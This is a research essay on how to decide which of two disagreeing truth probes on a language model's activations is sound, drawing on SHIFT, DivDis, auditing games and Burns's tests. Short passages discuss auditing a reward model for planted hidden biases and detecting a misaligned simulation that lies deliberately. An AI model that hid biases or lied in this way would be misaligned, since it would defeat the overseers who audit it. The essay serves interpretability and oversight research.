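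However, planted differences can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found obvious traces of the training topic in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, even when the models were processing unrelated text. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes much harder tests, auditing games in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

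There is also evidence that success on planted differences doesn't carry over to natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. They gave an agent one of these tools and asked it to predict whether editing a prompt would change a behaviour that nobody had planted. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over just reading the conversation. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

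### Why a description may be wrong or missing

**The verifier can't apply the description.** IC50 is the concentration of a compound needed to block half of some activity, so an IC50 above 100 micromolar can mean that the compound has little effect. A verifier that doesn't make this connection won't count a claim of such an IC50 as denying an effect.

Suppose the verifier recognises 90% of denials and mislabels 5% of other claims as denials. The description then seems to fit 58% of disagreements and 13% of agreements. Its pairwise score falls from 0.765 to about 0.73, and its precision falls from 32% to 24%. The errors would show up if an expert labelled a sample of the claims, or if a stronger verifier gave clearly different results.

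These errors can be large. In the D5 study, Zhong and colleagues had crowdworkers check 21 descriptions that their verifier had accepted, using held-out texts, and 13 passed. In the five examples they discuss in most detail, the gap between the two sets was smaller in people's judgments than in the verifier's. For informal tone, it was 8 percentage points instead of 24.

The choice of verifier also affects which descriptions pass. For the model with ten edited facts, Pope and colleagues found that an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with their usual verifier, but only 14 and 17 with two others. However, the same modification was easiest to describe with all three verifiers.

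**The description may name only a correlate of the cause.** "Mentions a placebo" could predict disagreements well on new claims from the same source, then fail on claims about materials, where placebos don't come up. If it is only a correlate, adding a mention of a placebo to a claim would leave *a* − *b* unchanged. If we already suspect that denial is the real cause, we can look only at claims that deny something and compare those where the probes disagree with those where they agree. A property that predicted disagreement only because it was correlated with denial should no longer separate the two groups.

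**The description reflects where the texts came from.** The test data in Noël's study contrasted artificial multiple-choice questions with real user requests. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would". Any direction that responds to format would do well on such data. If we took disagreements from one collection of claims and agreements from another, we could easily describe the difference between the collections instead. We would then get the same description by comparing the collections without the probes. Taking both sets from one collection removes the problem.

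**No short description exists.** The disagreements may be noise, have dozens of small causes, or depend on something that isn't in the text. In each case, we would expect low coverage and few descriptions that pass.

If retraining the probes shows that the disagreement isn't mostly noise, we can train a classifier to predict it from the text of the claims, much as Rida and colleagues did with tables. If the classifier succeeds on new claims, the text contains a pattern, even if the proposer couldn't name it. If it fails, we can look outside the claims next, for example in the prompts or in the model's judgement of its own answers.

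## Can people choose between probes from a description when they cannot label the items?

Once we know that A and B disagree about denials, we still have to work out which probe handles them badly. To do that, people need to know something about how a good truth probe should treat such claims, even if they can't say which claims are true. They may know that a property has no bearing on truth, that two answers contradict each other, or that nobody knows enough to be confident.

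### Properties that have no bearing on truth

In the secret-bit game, a probe that tracks the bit should give the same answer when we change the word "ally" to "rival" in the prompt. If two probes agree when the speaker is an ally and disagree when the speaker is a rival, exactly one of them has changed its answer. We can find out which one without knowing the bit, by running both probes on both versions of the prompt.

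People can use the description to decide what to change in the prompt. They can't tell from the description alone which probe is faulty, because "the speaker is a rival" only describes where the two scores differ, and either probe could be causing the difference.

The inference is weaker when the property is correlated with truth. Most untested compounds probably have no effect, so a probe that gives higher scores to denials about them may reflect sensible background knowledge. People would then have to judge whether the scores depend too much on denial, which is harder than judging whether they should depend on it at all. The rewording test avoids this problem by changing a denial's wording but not its meaning.

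### Answers that contradict each other

A reader who can't check whether a coating slows corrosion can still see that "this coating slows corrosion" and "this coating does not slow corrosion" can't both be true or both be false. So we can write the negation of every claim, run both probes on the pairs, and count how often each probe gives both claims in a pair the same label.

In the running example, all of A's training statements were affirmative, so A is more likely to be the faulty probe. Suppose B's score for a negated claim is the exact opposite of its score for the original, B's scores follow a standard normal distribution, and A's scores match B's except for a fault on negated claims. The table shows how often each probe would contradict itself.

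| Probe | Both true | Both false | One true, one false |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A, if it scores every denial 0.92 too high | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| A, if its scores are reversed on denials | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Either fault would be obvious from a few dozen pairs.

*Social Priors* includes a check of this kind, using copies of a model that were each fine-tuned to accept one description of the world and reject three others. If a truth probe works on these copies, negating the claims should lower the probe's scores for the description a copy accepts and raise them for the three it rejects. This happened in all 12 cases the researchers could test.

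Contradictions can discredit a probe, but a lack of contradictions is weak evidence in its favour, because false beliefs, such as an astrologer's, can also be roughly consistent. If neither probe produces contradictions, we need another way to choose between them.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Burns expected a model to have only a few truth-like features, and suggested choosing among them with questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these questions, a feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 50%, meaning "I don't know", while a feature for what the model believes should give a confident answer. If those are the only two candidates, the one that gives confident answers represents the model's belief.

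We would have to run this test on the probes' original scores, because standardising the scores on the uncheckable claims gives both probes the same spread and removes the difference we are looking for. It is better to compare each probe's spread on the technical claims with its own spread on easy statements than with the other probe's spread. If the first probe's spread is a quarter as large on the technical claims as on easy statements, and the second's is three quarters as large, the first is the better candidate for "what a human would say".

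But a probe can be confident even when there is no fact to know. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as typical liberal or conservative statements about what ought to happen. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. If the scores varied equally on both kinds of text, the share would be about half. It was below 60% for every method that worked without labels or learned from easy examples, although some of these methods ranked the maths solutions well. The mixture was artificial, and some methods seemed to separate the two kinds of text by their source. Still, the result suggests that confidence should not be treated as a sign of knowledge.

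*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes need a third category, "neither", for statements where the model has too little support for either the statement or its negation. An ordinary yes-or-no probe has to label every such statement true or false. The paper also reports that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions for truth.

Burns's test also fails when people are confidently wrong. A feature that represents human opinion would label a popular misconception "true" with high confidence, so the test doesn't help with some of the claims where human opinion and truth differ most.

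Burns sketched another test for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Suppose we can get answers from an honest simulation and a misaligned one, but don't know which is which. The misaligned one gives a false answer exactly when the two disagree. If it has to lie deliberately, its activations should contain information about when it is lying, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from its activations than from the honest one's. This test doesn't apply directly to our probes, because both read the same activations. To use it, we would have to prompt the model to answer in each role and record the activations separately.

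### Classifiers that behave identically

Samuel Marks, who studies the inner workings of language models, has proposed a more general version of our problem. Two classifiers give the same answer to every input in a limited collection, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way. The task is to work out which would be more accurate on the full range of inputs, without any labelled example on which they disagree.

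The problem has two forms:

- **Strict:** we have no inputs for the task from outside the limited collection. We can use unrelated text, such as the data the model originally learned from.
- **Relaxed:** we also have inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but no labels for them.

Describing a disagreement set requires access to the disputed claims, so it belongs to the relaxed form of the problem. In the strict form, we would have to work from the probe directions and activations on other text. Marks would prefer progress on the strict form, since we may not always have many examples of the difficult inputs.

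Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, showed how to solve a simple case. They used short biographies of professors and nurses to train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't show whether the task was to identify profession or gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its predictions matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

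Their method, called SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers on the training data. There were 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, most of them because they were about gender.
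3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

The table shows the results on the balanced test data. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
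| 55 features off, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no labelled male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by judgement also worked as well on average as choosing them with balanced labels, and better for the worst group. This depended on the researchers being able to interpret the features. When they tried to judge individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none.

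A reader of Marks's proposal questioned whether this was the strict form, because the researchers had interpreted the features using a large general collection of text, which probably mentions male nurses. Marks replied that the training biographies would have been enough to recognise a feature for female pronouns. The biographies couldn't have ruled out a feature that responds to those pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be a strange feature.

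A more serious criticism is that the task was too easy. Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained a new probe on an early layer. The probe reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT. Switching off just 10 features at the model's input, where each token still has little context, gave 85.6%, so individual words caused much of the bias. Hua concludes that this dataset can't show whether SHIFT is a good method.

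Marks agreed, and added that SHIFT may work only where deleting words would also work. Even then, SHIFT can reveal a correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the correlation beforehand. A description of disputed claims can also reveal an unnoticed correlation.

### "True" or "true according to smart humans"

Marks expects SHIFT to fail in the case that matters most here, where one classifier tracks what is true and another tracks what smart humans would consider true. The second classifier may use many features that amount to "true according to smart humans". Someone inspecting those features would have to distinguish them from features for "true", which could be as hard as the original problem.

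Some giveaways would remain. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a classifier would be suspect if it used a feature for how smart the asker is to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. Marks suggests interpreting features by their role in the model's computation as well as by the texts that activate them. If one feature takes its input from features about the author's reputation and another from features about chemistry, we might be able to tell them apart even if the same claims activate both.

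Another suggestion is to work on problems where the bad classifier must rely on something obviously suspicious. For example, two classifiers might be meant to predict whether the contents of a vault with cameras are safe, but one actually predicts whether the camera footage will look normal. Its answers must depend on the cameras, and people can recognise this as wrong without knowing what is in the vault. Relying on popular opinion is less clearly suspicious, because what people believe is also evidence about what is true.

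Belief and truth may be separable inside current models. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction for what people of a past era believed, and it was nearly at right angles to their truth probe. This doesn't show that a model will represent the two separately on questions where nobody alive knows the answer. But old beliefs are useful for testing probes, because we often know both what people thought and whether they were right.

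### The contrarian objection

Suppose we compare two probes and find that one half of the disagreement set fits the description "popular beliefs that A rejects and B accepts". A may be tracking truth while B tracks popular opinion, in which case these disputed claims are popular and false. Or B may be tracking truth while A rejects popular beliefs whether or not they are true, in which case the claims are popular and true. A reader who can't check the claims would write the same description in both cases.

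The easy statements rule out a probe that is contrarian on every subject, since it would label "Paris is in France" false, but not one that is contrarian only on subjects where misconceptions are common. Someone could create the second kind by accident, for example by training a probe on a collection of health myths in which nearly every familiar-sounding claim is false.

How often A rejects popular beliefs may help people choose between the probes. If A rejects 90% of the popular beliefs in a field where people are usually right, it is probably rejecting them because they are popular. If it rejects 15%, it may be picking out the false ones. People would need only a rough idea of how often popular beliefs in the field are wrong, which they could get from similar beliefs that scientists have already tested.

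### How a description changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows when a description should change our minds. Let *D* be the description, and suppose for now that exactly one of the two probes is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{A right}\mid D)}{P(\text{B right}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{A right})}{P(\text{B right})} \times \frac{P(D\mid \text{A right})}{P(D\mid \text{B right})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability of finding this description if A were right, which depends on how likely B is to have a fault that produces it. The denominator depends in the same way on A's possible faults. The description therefore changes the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

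Here are three invented cases, starting from even odds:

| Description | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Odds that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular beliefs that A rejects, when contrarian probes are as common as conformist ones | 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 |
| Popular beliefs that A rejects, when contrarian probes are rare | 20% | 2% | 10 to 1 |
| Denials that A accepts and B rejects, when A has had no training on negation | 5% | 20% | 1 to 4 |

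The same description leaves the odds unchanged in the first row and makes A a strong favourite in the second, only because the rows assume different frequencies of contrarian probes. A linear probe can become contrarian by giving the popular-belief feature a negative weight, so a likelihood ratio of 10 may be far too optimistic. Representing popular opinion may help a model predict text more than representing its opposite would, but that doesn't make contrarian probes rare if they don't need a separate feature.

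In the third row, the description alone might not favor either probe, because B could be scoring denials too low or A could be scoring them too high. The information about training makes a fault in A more likely. The contradiction test would then give much stronger evidence, since a probe that handles negation properly should rarely score both a claim and its negation as true.

These odds compare A only with B. Both probes could fail to track truth, so odds of 10 to 1 in favour of A don't mean that A is probably right about the disputed claims.

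### How well people judge explanations

People would have to estimate the probabilities in the table from their sense of which faults are plausible. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how often people pick the better of two truth probes from a description. In the SHIFT experiment, the researchers judged the features themselves, and they already knew that gender was the problem because they had built the dataset.

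The closest evidence comes from models of people's preferences. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ran one experiment with 450 people on moral dilemmas and another with 449 people on films. Each participant made 20 choices between two options, such as two films. A model then estimated how much the participant cared about ten qualities, such as emotional depth or action.

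Some participants could also approve or remove the model's guesses about why they had made each choice. For these people, the researchers compared a version of the model that used this feedback with one that used only the choices. Participants saw each version's summary of their preferences and said which they preferred. They also rated predictions for new pairs of options. Where possible, the researchers selected pairs on which the two versions disagreed.

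On moral dilemmas, the feedback made the model 4.5 percentage points more accurate, and people preferred its summaries by an average of 0.47 points on a six-point scale. On films, the feedback did not improve accuracy, which fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, yet people preferred the summaries by 1.07 points and also rated the feedback version's predictions higher. The researchers computed accuracy after refitting the models with better settings, so the accuracy figures don't describe exactly the versions people saw, but it is still worrying that people preferred the summaries more strongly on the task where accuracy had not improved.

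This is probably because people had just approved some of the statements behind those summaries. Readers of a description of disputed claims could make a similar mistake by favouring the probe that agrees with their own view of popular opinion. They would also be in a worse position than these participants, who at least knew which film they wanted to watch.

This wouldn't be hard to test. We could plant a known fault in one probe of each pair, show people the description but not the claims, and count how often they choose the sound probe. Some pairs should include a contrarian, to see whether people notice that possibility.

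### Using a few trusted labels

A few well-chosen labels can help a lot in choosing between probes. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method for images and text. Suppose that in the training images all the cows stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to classify the training images correctly, but on a separate set of unlabelled images, training pushes the heads' answers to be statistically independent of each other. One head may then learn the animal and another the background.

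To choose a head, DivDis gets labels for the images on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. A single labelled picture of a cow in a desert could be enough. In one experiment, where each image combined a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or truck, one label was enough to pick the better of two heads. On harder tasks, DivDis did better with 4 labels than two other methods did with 128.

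Each disputed claim we label is evidence for one of our two probes and against the other. If the better probe is right on 90% of the 640 disputed claims, labelling three of them at random and taking the majority picks that probe 97% of the time. If we drew from all 10,000 claims instead, we would need about 47 labels to get three disputed claims. The number of labels needed rises quickly when the probes are more evenly matched. If the better one is right on only 60% of disputed claims, we need to label about 65 of them to pick it 95% of the time.

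Lee and colleagues also proved a general bound. With *N* candidates, the following number of random labels is enough to find the best one with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where *Δ* is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. For two probes with error rates of 10% and 90% on the disputed claims, and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 14 labels. That is cautious, since three are enough in this case. For 1,024 candidates with the same gap, it is only 34 labels, whereas discarding them one at a time by comparing descriptions would take 1,023 comparisons. With so many candidates, though, the two best would probably be much closer together. The bound also assumes random labels, so it doesn't cover the practice of labelling the most disputed items.

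We can't easily label the claims that truth probes disagree about. Anyone can recognise a cow in a desert, but labelling a claim about a coating may require a six-month corrosion test. If people guess instead, their mistakes will tend to follow popular opinion, and the labels will favour a probe that also follows it.

A description offers a cheaper option, which is to label checkable claims of the same kind. If the disputed claims are denials, we can test both probes on denials about well-known drugs. If they are popular beliefs, we can use popular beliefs that scientists have settled:

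| Settled popular belief | Truthful probe | Conformist probe | Contrarian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: "Smoking causes lung cancer" | true | true | false |
| False: "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" | false | true | false |

We need false popular beliefs to tell a truthful probe from a conformist, and true ones to tell it from a contrarian. Suppose a truthful probe would wrongly reject 5% of true popular beliefs of some kind, and a contrarian would reject 90%. If A rejects one of these beliefs, the odds that it is a contrarian rather than truthful rise by a factor of 18.

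The two uses of labels rely on different assumptions about generalisation. When we label disputed claims directly, we assume that the claims we managed to label are typical of those we didn't. That may be false if a laboratory tests only the claims that are cheapest to test. When we label checkable claims of the described kind, we assume that a probe works the same way on them as on uncheckable ones, and that the description identifies why the probes disagree. This is a stronger assumption, and the mixed evidence on generalisation from easy to hard examples gives us reason to doubt it. For example, a probe might go against the accepted view on obscure health claims but still classify "smoking causes cancer" as true because that fact is so famous.

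We can make the assumption more likely to hold by choosing checkable claims that are as similar as possible to the disputed ones. A laboratory's unpublished results would be ideal, because the model can't have been trained on them. We should compare the probes' scores as well as their answers, as in the earlier tests on easy claims.

If we can label only twenty items, it seems sensible to choose mostly checkable claims and a few disputed ones. If the probe that does better on checkable denials is wrong about most of the disputed denials we test, either the description missed the cause or the probe doesn't generalise.

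Sometimes people can choose without any labels. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the part of an image each head relied on, which showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. They knew the task was about vehicles, so they could choose the right head from a single image. This is similar to choosing a probe from a description, but much easier, because they knew exactly which part of the image should matter.

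All these methods need at least one good candidate. On a set of bird photos in which the training labels always matched the background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on its worst group. The same selection step applied to two classifiers trained in the ordinary way reached only 36.0%, because ordinary training tends to produce classifiers that rely on the same misleading feature.
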